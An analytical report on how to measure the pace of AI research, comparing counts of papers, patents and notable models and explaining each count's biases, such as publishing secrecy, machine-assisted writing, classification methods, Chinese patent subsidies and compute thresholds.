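Companies now develop over 90% of notable models, but they write few of the most-cited papers on their own. They wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021 without outside co-authors, 19 of those from 2022, 7 from 2023 and 6 from 2024. More collaboration with universities does not explain the fall, because the count including joint papers also dropped, from 48 for 2021 to 32 for 2023.

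The list is limited to 100 papers, so companies could also have lost places because universities wrote more influential papers. Stanford HAI attributes the fall to competition, which it says has led many industrial laboratories to publish less often or give fewer details. Its data on models are consistent with this explanation. In 2020, developers were about as likely to release a notable model's training code as to withhold it. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for 4. Stanford HAI also reports that AI companies became less transparent in the latest year, after their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024.

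A widely cited paper may disclose little about the model it describes. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited AI publications of 2023, but it omits the model's training compute, which outsiders can only estimate.

Companies' secrecy about their research hardly affects the total number of AI papers. They write only about a tenth of them, so if they all stopped publishing, the count would fall by roughly as much as it grows in a good year, but outsiders could no longer see most work on the leading models. Slow growth in the count is therefore weak evidence that those models are improving slowly.

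### Papers written with language models

Language models may inflate the count by making papers easier to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in vocabulary to detect machine-assisted writing in later ones. They dated each author's adoption of a language model from the first abstract that exceeded a threshold, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. They excluded core AI research so that the boom in AI would not distort the comparison. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers mainly social science.

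The method Kusumegi and colleagues used tends to date adoption to an author's busy months, because an author who posts five papers in a month has five chances to exceed the threshold. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) made this objection in a published comment, and according to Contaldi they found a positive effect even for made-up adoption dates. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the original finding. Kusumegi and colleagues say they did not establish cause and effect.

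Contaldi fitted growth trends to arXiv's monthly submissions and looked for breaks, which avoided the need to detect machine-written text. Papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year until November 2025, in line with arXiv's history, so three years of chatbots had had no visible effect on their number. From December 2025 to September 2026 they ran 17% above trend, a rise that began soon after the release of models that can work on long tasks unaided. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and papers with a single author increased fastest. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's own paper in under four hours, work he estimates would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

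These results are compatible with the earlier study if few researchers had adopted language models by 2024. If one author in ten had adopted them and wrote 36% more, the total would have risen by under 4%, too little to be noticeable.

The effect of language models on the number of AI papers is less clear. Papers tagged "artificial intelligence" were 5% below their trend in 2026, and those on computation and language were 21% below. Contaldi concludes that the rapid growth of AI papers since 2022 reflects a real expansion of the field. But his baseline trend begins in 2022, so it already includes any papers that chatbots added early on. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that they did add some. It analysed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found that machine-modified text was most common, and growing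 fastest, in computer science. Such text was also more common in shorter papers and among authors who post often. Some of the growth in AI papers since 2022 is therefore probably due to writing becoming easier, but nobody has separated this effect from growth in research.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions, and each of them affects the data:

- In 2025 it began to require proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles and opinion pieces in computer science. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results.
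- Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.
- Authors who submit unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a one-year ban. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* adds that they must afterwards have each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it.
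- Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers a month.

The monthly limit had no visible effect at first. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025. Still, an analyst who finds a sudden change in the number of AI papers on arXiv near any of these dates should check whether the cause was a change in research or only in the rules.

A much larger burst of machine-written papers came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, equal to nearly a fifth of the mathematics papers on arXiv in September 2025. They solve or make progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had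 given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so the batch is not just padding. But the number of manuscripts is almost twice the number of problems they address, and a count of AI papers would leave out most or all of the batch because its subject is mathematics.

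### Citations and top conferences as a correction

Counting citations instead of papers is meant to filter out work that nobody uses. The list of the 100 most-cited AI papers seems fairly stable. The United States contributed to 50 of the top 100 papers from 2023 and China to 34, both when Stanford HAI first published the list and a year later. Because the list always has 100 papers, it can show which country is ahead but not whether research is speeding up.

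Each new paper adds its own references, so even a large number of weak papers raises total citations. Citation data are also incomplete. In CSET's data, only a little over 70% of English-language AI papers from 2010 to 2022 had citation records. Country rankings can also depend on the type of publication. In 2020, China received 20.7% of citations to AI journal articles and the United States 19.8%, but the United States received 40.1% of citations to AI conference papers and China 11.8%.

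Language models have also begun to change what researchers cite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted the models cited work that was about four and a half months newer on average, and were 12% more likely to cite books. Invented references are a smaller problem for citation counts, because a reference to a paper that does not exist adds nothing to a real paper's count. The Next Web reports that one paper in 277 contained at least one invented reference in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

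An analyst can instead count only papers from leading conferences, where reviewers have already judged the work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. This approach avoids most arguments over classifiers, and some evidence suggests that reviewers can avoid being swayed by polished prose. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that more complex writing was associated with higher review scores among papers written without a language model, but with lower scores among machine-assisted papers.

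That evidence comes from a time when models were much weaker, and peer review has since changed. An estimated 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI, according to a *Nature* report that Contaldi cites. The number of acceptances also depends on how many papers the organisers choose to accept, so it can rise or level off without any change in research. And if a company keeps a new training method to itself, there is no paper to cite or review, so neither correction can add it to the count.

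## Counting patents

Companies write only about a tenth of AI papers, but they own most AI patents. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) reports that businesses held 85% to 91% of US AI patents granted from 1990 to 2019, and universities 3% to 10%, depending on how AI is defined. Patent counts therefore cover commercial research that paper counts largely miss. But they are harder to interpret, because whether someone applies for a patent depends on fees, court rulings and competitors as well as on the invention.

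### Applications, families and grants

A patent starts as an application to a national or regional office. The applicant then has 12 months to file for the same invention in other countries, or about 30 months through an international procedure that WIPO runs. Most offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. Meanwhile, an examiner checks whether the invention is new and not obvious. The office then grants or refuses the patent, often two years or more after filing, though many applicants give up before that.

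Suppose a company files for an invention in China in March 2024, and a year later in the United States, in Japan and at the European Patent Office. A count of applications includes the invention four times, once in 2024 and three times in 2025. A count of published families includes it once, in September 2025. A count of grants leaves it out until 2026 or later, and may then include it up to four times.

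Families are the best of these units for counting inventions. Applications, dated by filing, are closest in time to the research, but the last 18 months of the series are always incomplete. Grants have passed an examination, which removes some of the weakest claims, but their timing depends on how fast the office works. For example, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted about 30% more patents in 2010 than in 2009, without a matching rise in inventors' productivity.

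### Four definitions of an AI patent

Patent offices give each patent codes for its technology, but neither the US nor the Chinese office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to decide for themselves which patents count as AI. Hötte and colleagues applied four existing methods to the same US grants to see how much the choice of method matters.

The keyword method counts a patent as AI if its title, abstract, claims or description contains any of about 40 terms that the economist Iain Cockburn and colleagues listed in 2018. The terms come from symbolic systems ("pattern recognition"), learning ("neural networks") and robotics ("computer vision"). Anyone can repeat the search, but the result depends on who chose the terms. Four of them alone (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) would have found most of the same patents.

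The citation method relies on patents' references to scientific papers. Hötte and colleagues used a database that matches these references to papers, kept only the reliable matches, and counted every patent that cited at least one paper in Web of Science's AI category. This method misses patents that cite no research, and only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 cited any.

WIPO's method, published in 2019 after patent experts checked it, combines search terms with technology codes. Some terms or codes are enough on their own to identify an AI patent, while others count only in combination, so that a word with many meanings doesn't bring in patents from unrelated fields.

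The USPTO identifies AI patents with a machine-learning classifier. For each of eight branches of AI, such as speech, vision and hardware, its researchers chose a "seed" set of patents that several classification systems placed in that branch. They used patent families, codes and citations to find everything connected to the seed, then drew an "anti-seed" set at random from the remaining patents. They trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart from their abstracts, claims and citations, then used it to rate all the other patents. Staff checked a small sample by hand.

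| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth from 2000 to 2009 | Growth from 2010 to 2019 | Average yearly growth, 2000–09 | Average yearly growth, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% | 5% | 21% |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 132% | 91% | 10% | 11% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 121% | 302% | 9% | 18% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 116% | 107% | 9% | 12% |

Some accounts give 67,187 for the keyword method. That figure comes from an early version of the study and still appears in the appendix of the published article.

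Together the methods flagged about 732,000 patents, but all four flagged only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. This percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the keyword set, the smallest of the four, is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4%. But even within the keyword set, only 19% of the patents appear in all three other sets.

Hötte and colleagues also report that AI patenting sped up in the 2010s according to the keyword and WIPO methods but slowed according to the citation and USPTO methods. The table clearly shows the speed-up, but the slowdown depends on how growth is calculated. Under the citation and USPTO methods, growth from the first year of the decade to the last was lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s, while the average yearly growth rate was slightly higher. Only the average includes the growth from 2009 to 2010, when the US office granted many more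 patents of every kind.

Comparing AI patents with all US patents avoids the problem. Total grants grew by an average of 1% a year in the 2000s and 8% a year in the 2010s. AI patents grew faster than the total in both decades by all four methods. Between the decades, their lead shrank from about 9 percentage points a year to 3 by the citation method and from 8 to 4 by the USPTO method. It widened from 4 to 13 by the keyword method and from 8 to 10 by WIPO's. These differences are uncertain because each decade provides only ten yearly rates. In paired tests for the 2010s, no two methods differed significantly in their growth.

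The keyword count may have grown partly because applicants changed their vocabulary. An applicant who wrote "statistical model" in 2005 might have called the same thing "machine learning" in 2018, and Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the keyword and WIPO methods may reflect a few fashionable terms. The USPTO's broad definition, by contrast, includes much ordinary computing, which was growing more slowly.

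Other findings hold under all four methods. AI's share of US patents rose from 1–2% in the 1990s to between 3% and 17% in 2019, and IBM, Microsoft and Google were among the top five owners. Any one of the methods is enough to show that AI patenting has grown, but showing that it has accelerated requires at least two, preferably including one that doesn't depend on vocabulary.

### Newer classifiers

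Later researchers have mostly replaced word lists with language models. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that the USPTO's classifier is too inaccurate for serious use. They estimate its precision (the share of flagged patents that are about AI) at 40.5% and its recall (the share of AI patents that it flags) at 37.5%.

Errors of that size can nearly cancel out in a total. If 40.5% of the 595,047 patents the USPTO method identified are really about AI, it found about 241,000 AI patents. If those are 37.5% of all AI patents, the true total is about 643,000, only 8% more than the original count. But most of the patents counted would not be about AI, so a ranking of companies based on them could be badly wrong. A growth rate could also be badly wrong if the classifier's accuracy changed over time.

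Fang and colleagues retrained PatentSBERTa, a language model built for patent texts, on the USPTO's labelled examples. They report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3% on examples held back from the seed and anti-seed sets, which are probably easier to classify than borderline patents. Precision also depends on how common AI patents are. A classifier that finds 91% of AI patents and wrongly flags 3% of the others has a precision of 97% when half the patents in the test set are about AI. Its precision falls to 77% when only a tenth are.

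The researchers then ran the classifier on the English abstracts and claims of Chinese patents. They had no labelled Chinese examples to test it on, but the patents it flagged cited US AI patents much more heavily than other Chinese patents did, which suggests that it was finding AI inventions. It classified 183,302 of the patents China granted in 2023 as AI patents, and 48,197 of those the United States granted, about a fifth of all grants in each country.

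A larger dataset covers more countries but is less current. For *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation*, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) did a rough sort of nearly 100 million patent records using keywords and technology codes. They had GPT-4 label a sample based on titles and abstracts, trained a first classifier on about 60,000 of these labels, and used all three tools to assemble a million examples for a second, more exact classifier. The final dataset contains 2,356,204 AI patents. Any consistent error in GPT-4's labels will have passed into the final classifier, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. The records end in 2020, so the dataset is useful for history but not for judging the current pace.

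### How fast AI patents are growing

The most widely quoted series is the AI Index's count of patent grants, which Stanford HAI takes from PATSTAT. It rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, an average of 29% a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. In 2024, however, grants rose by 8.2%, a rate at which they would take almost nine years to double. That latest figure does not fit Stanford HAI's description of the growth as exponential.

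Late records probably don't explain the slower growth in 2024. The previous edition of the AI Index first put the 2023 patent total at 122,511, up 29.6% in a year, and the first count for 2024 is only 7% higher than that. The new edition's figures imply a 2023 total of about 121,200, so the count for that year has not grown since it was first published.

The slowdown seems to have come from outside China. In the previous edition, China had 69.7% of the 2023 grants, or about 85,400. It had about 98,000 in 2024, 15% more, while grants in the rest of the world fell by roughly a tenth. This fits Fang and colleagues' observation that US patenting of all kinds has declined since 2020, though grants from some other countries may also have been slower to appear in PATSTAT.

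China's share of the 2024 grants was 74.2%, up from under 20% a decade earlier. The US share was 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. The edition's text gives the number of US grants as 15,290, apparently a misprint for the 15,920 in its chart, which matches the percentage. South Korea leads in grants per person, with 14.3 for every 100,000 inhabitants. Luxembourg comes second, with about 80 patents in total.

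Other counts give very different totals. Fang and colleagues' figures for China and the United States in 2023 add up to 231,499, nearly twice the AI Index's number for the whole world. The data company IFI CLAIMS' count of AI patent grants first passed 100,000 in its July 2026 edition, according to Esfandiari's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), but the AI Index's count had passed that mark by 2023. Only growth within a single series is very informative, and even that needs to be compared with the growth of patenting as a whole. Patent applications of all kinds rose by 6% in 2025 to a record 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

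Patenting in generative AI is growing much faster. The number of patent families nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, rising by about 35% in 2024, to 18,862, and then doubling to 37,808 in 2025, according to WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026). Growth therefore accelerated, although this conclusion rests on only two annual rates. In 2025 there were 14,100 families on large language models, nearly three times as many as on generative adversarial networks, an older image-generation method that had previously been the leading category. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) attributes over 43,000 of the families published in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the total, to inventors in China. It also gives compound growth rates of 92% a year for the United States and 210% for Japan.

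WIPO counts patent families by year of publication, so its total for 2025 should be nearly complete. Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes from the delay between filing and publication that the recent numbers are "likely even higher", but that would be true of a count by filing date, not of WIPO's.

The surge in generative AI patent families is compatible with slow growth in AI patent grants. Generative AI made up 8.7% of AI families in 2025, which implies about 435,000 AI families in total, more than three times the number of grants the AI Index counted for 2024. WIPO's definition of AI may be broader, and many published applications will never become patents. Most of the others still await a decision, so AI grants could pick up again in 2026 and 2027 even if companies have stopped increasing their filings.

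### Subsidies and targets in China

Because China receives about three-quarters of AI patent grants, anything that inflates Chinese patenting inflates the world total. From around 2000, Chinese local governments paid applicants' fees and gave bonuses for patents, and the national plan for 2016–20 set a target of 12 invention patents for every 10,000 people. An applicant who can profit from the subsidy alone has a reason to file for an invention with no commercial value. In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June and to phase out remaining patent subsidies by 2025. The plan for 2021–25 replaced the target with one for "high-value" patents.

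Subsidies surely raised the number of Chinese AI patents, but they do not explain most of the growth. They were available in every field, so dividing AI patents by all patents should remove much of their effect. In Fang and colleagues' data, AI's share of granted Chinese patents still rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023. Some of the effect remains if some local governments paid extra for AI patents, or if applicants described ordinary software as AI to please officials.

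The withdrawal of the subsidies also helps test how much they drove filing. Chinese AI patent grants grew by about 15% in 2024, when many would have come from applications filed after June 2021. Xinhua reports that applicants in China filed 1.9 million patent applications of all kinds in 2025, nearly half the world total. If subsidies had been the main reason for filing, the numbers should have dropped by then. Other incentives remain, however, including a lower tax rate for firms that qualify as high-technology enterprises, partly on the basis of their patents.

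Analysts often count only international patent families, those with applications in more than one country, because few people pay for translations and foreign lawyers to protect a worthless invention. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* puts international families at about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025, or some 3,400. It attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants filing mostly at home. But many applicants file abroad only later, so the count always misses some of the newest families that will become international. A Chinese company that sells only in China also has little reason to file elsewhere, however good its invention.

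### US court rulings

US courts have made some AI inventions harder to patent. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to patents that only used established machine-learning methods on a new kind of data. Such rulings can reduce the number of patents granted without any change in research. They also encourage lawyers to describe the same software as a technical improvement to a machine, which changes the wording that keyword searches and classifiers rely on to identify AI patents.

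The effect of *Alice* is hard to find in the counts. The US share of AI grants peaked in 2015, the year after the ruling, but China's growth would have pushed it down anyway. In Hötte and colleagues' study, a fall in grants due to the ruling should have shown up under all four definitions, but under two of them grants grew faster in the 2010s. The ruling may have kept the counts lower than they would otherwise have been, but the trend doesn't show by how much.

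### Secrecy and defensive filing

A company that patents a training method has to tell its competitors how it works. If it keeps the method secret and runs the model on its own machines, competitors may never find out. A patent would also be hard to enforce, because the company would have trouble proving that competitors had copied the method inside their own data centres. Secrecy is therefore often the better protection for the techniques behind leading models, and it keeps them out of patent counts. Open publication also keeps inventions out of the counts, because once a method has appeared in a paper, no one else can validly patent it, and in most countries its inventors cannot either unless they filed first.

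A company can lead in AI patents without being a leading developer of AI models. IBM owned the most commercial AI patents by all four of Hötte and colleagues' methods, with between 5% and 9% of the total. It is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as having produced the most notable models since 2014. The patents are older than many of the models, so the comparison is rough, but an analyst who had used patents to predict which companies would lead in AI would have overestimated IBM.

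Patent counts can also fail to track progress over time. According to Fang and colleagues, US grants for natural language processing, the branch of AI that includes language models, reached 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately until 2023, even though language models improved enormously in those years. Part of the decline reflects the general fall in US grants, and patents on the newest methods would not yet have been granted, but anyone relying on this series would have missed the most important development in the field.

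Defensive filing, by contrast, raises the count. A company may patent an invention it has no plans to use, either to block rivals or to have something to bargain with if one sues. Each company's filing then gives the others a reason to file, and the count can rise quickly without a matching rise in invention. WIPO's report on generative AI, as Loeb & Loeb quote it, presents decisions about what to patent as a way to compete in "an increasingly crowded field". Patent documents do not state why the applicant filed, so no available count separates defensive patents from the rest.

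### Citations as a measure of quality

Analysts often measure a patent's influence by the number of its forward citations, which are references to it in later patents. Stanford HAI, which counts these citations by patent family, credits the United States with 51.9% of forward citations to AI patents, against 29.8% for China and 6.9% for Japan. Together with the US share of grants, 12.1%, these figures seem to show that the average US patent is more than ten times as influential as the average Chinese one.

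In that comparison, the 12.1% covers only grants in 2024, while the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024. The US share of grants was much higher in the earlier years, and patents from those years have had longer to collect citations. A fair comparison would use patents granted in the same year and count the citations each received within a fixed period, such as five years.

Another distortion is home bias, the tendency of patents to cite others from the same country, which Stanford HAI finds to be strong everywhere. This matters because patents from some countries contain more citations than patents from others. US applicants have a legal duty to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, and their patents tend to have long reference lists.

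Suppose that country A has 100 patents that each make 10 citations, and country B has 400 patents of equal quality that each make one. In both countries, 80% of citations go to domestic patents. Country A's patents receive 800 citations from home and 80 from abroad, and country B's receive 320 from home and 200 from abroad. Country A receives 63% of the citations with 20% of the patents, only because its applicants cite more.

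Counting only foreign citations does not fully solve the problem, since in this example it would make country B look far more influential. The better correction is to compare the share of each country's citations that go to the other, which here is 20% in both directions. This difference in measurement may explain why two recent accounts of the United States and China seem to conflict. Stanford HAI states that US filings cite Chinese patents often, while Chinese filings cite US patents much less. Fang and colleagues provide better evidence of who is learning from whom, because they adjust for the number of citations made and the number of patents available to cite. They find that Chinese AI inventors rely more on US work than US inventors do on Chinese work.

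Fang and colleagues also tried a measure that does not depend on citations: the change in a company's share price when news of its patent becomes public. By this measure, AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries. US patents were worth more than Chinese ones, which the researchers attributed to the size and value of the two markets. The results are evidence that Chinese AI patents have some value, but the measure covers only listed companies. It leaves out universities and unlisted state-owned firms, which have a larger role in AI patenting in China than in the US.

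## Counting models and forecasting how many will pass a legal threshold

Counts of models cover the leading developers better than counts of papers or patents do, because a company that wants customers has to release a model even if it publishes no papers and files no patents. But the result depends on which models qualify, and three counts give very different impressions of 2025.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
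|---|---|---|
| Notable models released | 98 | 95 |
| Known models above 10²⁵ FLOP (running total) | 24 at the end of the year | 33 by June |
| Models uploaded to Hugging Face | about 751,000 | about 1,181,000 |

The numbers of notable models and of uploads to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post a model, come from charts in the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index. The running total covers models above the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning quote Epoch AI's 2024 figure in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the June 2025 figure comes from a list Epoch AI published.

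Uploads to Hugging Face grew by 57% in 2025, after more than doubling in 2024. Many are small experiments, compressed copies, or existing models retrained for a narrow purpose. The number of uploads is therefore better evidence of how many people work with AI models than of how fast the best models are improving.

The number of models above a compute threshold depends heavily on the threshold chosen. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, about ten times as many as were above 10²⁵. Epoch classed only 156 of the 324 as notable. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* divides the models above 10²³ FLOP by field, such as language or vision. A model can appear in several fields, so adding up the counts for each field overstates the total.

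### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI considers only systems that learn from data and have been trained, which excludes even influential theoretical designs. A system must also pass one of the notability tests.

The performance test takes the most judgement. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It also accepts other convincing evidence of leading performance. GraphCast, a weather model, qualified through comparisons on a weather database that is not a formal benchmark. Staff may also admit a model that is unusually cheap for how well it performs an important task.

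Models that are expensive to train qualify at once, while cheaper ones may take years to get enough citations. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If the most expensive model cost $400 million, the 1% rule would set the cost threshold at $4 million.

These rules tend to exaggerate companies' share of the newest models. Companies working alone developed 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), companies working with universities developed five, and a university working alone developed one. Universities led until 2014. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that companies' share had jumped from 60% in 2023 to about 90% in 2024, a year for which Epoch had identified no purely academic models. Stanford HAI warned against taking that zero literally, because academic work often takes longer to gain recognition.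 Companies do dominate, since few universities can afford to train large models, but some of the jump was probably due to this delay.

### Did the number of notable models fall?

The last two editions of the AI Index both reported that developers had released fewer notable models than the year before.

| Year of release | Count in the 2025 edition | Count in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
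| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

The 2025 edition showed a 42% fall in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, the growing complexity of the technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain it. Eleven months later Epoch had added 37 models to the total for 2024 and the fall had shrunk to 18%, so more than half of the original decline was due to missing data.

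The reported fall in 2025 was only three models, so four late additions would turn it into a rise. The first published counts were 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, an increase of 56%. The true increase could be larger, because Stanford HAI took its data for 2025 almost five weeks earlier in the year than its data for 2024. First counts also rose for both leading countries, from 40 to 50 for the United States and from 15 to 30 for China, although the 2026 edition reports declines in releases in all major geographic areas. If late additions raise the total for 2025 by the same proportion as they raised the total for 2024, it will reach about 153. But if Epoch has become quicker at finding new models, both that projection and the 56% are too high.

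Changes in the rules make the comparison less certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not give the date when the citation test rose to 5,000, but a fall in the totals for older years suggests that the stricter test may already have applied to the 2026 edition. The totals for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 to 259 between the two editions, and late additions could only have raised them. A stricter test would make the rise from 61 to 95 more impressive. But staff discretion, which was not among the tests that Kumar and Manning listed in April 2025, may have let in some models that would not have qualified before.

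The evidence therefore does not support the reported fall in 2025, and the number of notable models probably rose, though nobody yet knows by how much. Epoch AI had noticed the same pattern earlier. In a copy of its database from a year before, the apparent decline began in an earlier year, so the peak shifts to a later year as records are added.

### Variants and unreleased models

Developers often train one large base model, then train it further to make several products. When Epoch finds many related models, it prefers to list the version that used the most compute, but it adds others that are notable in their own right. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Because a few companies release so many of the models, the total can rise when just one of them starts to release new versions more often.

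Counting only base models gives a much lower figure. Stanford HAI counted 105 notable models for 2023, and about two months later Epoch AI, using the same database, put the number of notable base models released that year at 70. Variants presumably account for most of the difference. For example, DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch's forecast counts the two as one model.

That rule is hard to apply when developers do not disclose how they made their models. The list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out variants of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B but has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built both on GPT-4o itself, those three entries share one base model.

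Laws may count models and compute in yet another way. European guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ for further training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above California's threshold, but an analyst who looked only at Epoch's main column could put the model below it.

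The counts include some models that their developers have not released. The first count for 2024 included ten of these, a sixth of the total. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time.

No count includes models that their developers have never mentioned. In May 2025 Epoch AI thought that the largest models of any period would probably be publicly known. That assumption is now less safe, because OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 came from an unreleased model, and outsiders have little basis for judging how large such models are.

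### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI has high-precision estimates of training compute for only 9 of the 33 models on its list. Another 14 estimates are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Across its database, Epoch aims for 90% of its most confident estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value. The factor is 10 for its middle grade and 31 for speculative estimates.

Sometimes a developer discloses a model's rough cost but no technical details. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

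If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch can work backwards from benchmark scores:

1. For each benchmark, it takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-curve relating their scores to their compute. It uses only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because better training methods get higher scores from the same compute.
2. It reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score.
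3. It takes the median of these estimates across all the benchmarks.

Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fitting in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. For these it relies on the likely base model and the developer's computing resources. For video generators it compares the quality of the output with that of Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP.

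Estimates of training compute can depend on judgement when a model is near a threshold. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. Epoch instead put Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. If all of them were above it, the total in mid-2025 would have been 55.

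The list has only two models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch's probable range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so it may have been below the threshold, which would reduce the count to one.

### A forecast from total computing power

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with all the computing power used for AI and worked down to individual models:

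1. They projected the total. The compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and efficiency gave 3.4 times a year for all AI computing. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which produced growth of about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work.
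3. They assumed that the year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among bands of model size, each covering a factor of ten. In the past, each band had received about ten times as much compute as the one below it. About 90% therefore went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 9% to the next band.
5. They drew models at random from each band until its compute was used up, then counted the models above each threshold. They repeated the process 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares.

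The forecast was 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. These 90% ranges cover only uncertainty about the inputs and don't account for models missing from Epoch's list.

Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. Kumar and Manning call their three-to-one weighting subjective. They also note that another model, from Epoch, puts training's share of compute in 2024 at 90% instead of 40%.

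They checked the method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. However, they had set the method's parameters using data from 2017 to 2023, so the check does not test whether it can predict later years. Some of the ranges were also wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

### Why a fixed threshold captures more models each year

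Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would be within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast stayed between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, though the range was about 6 to 35.

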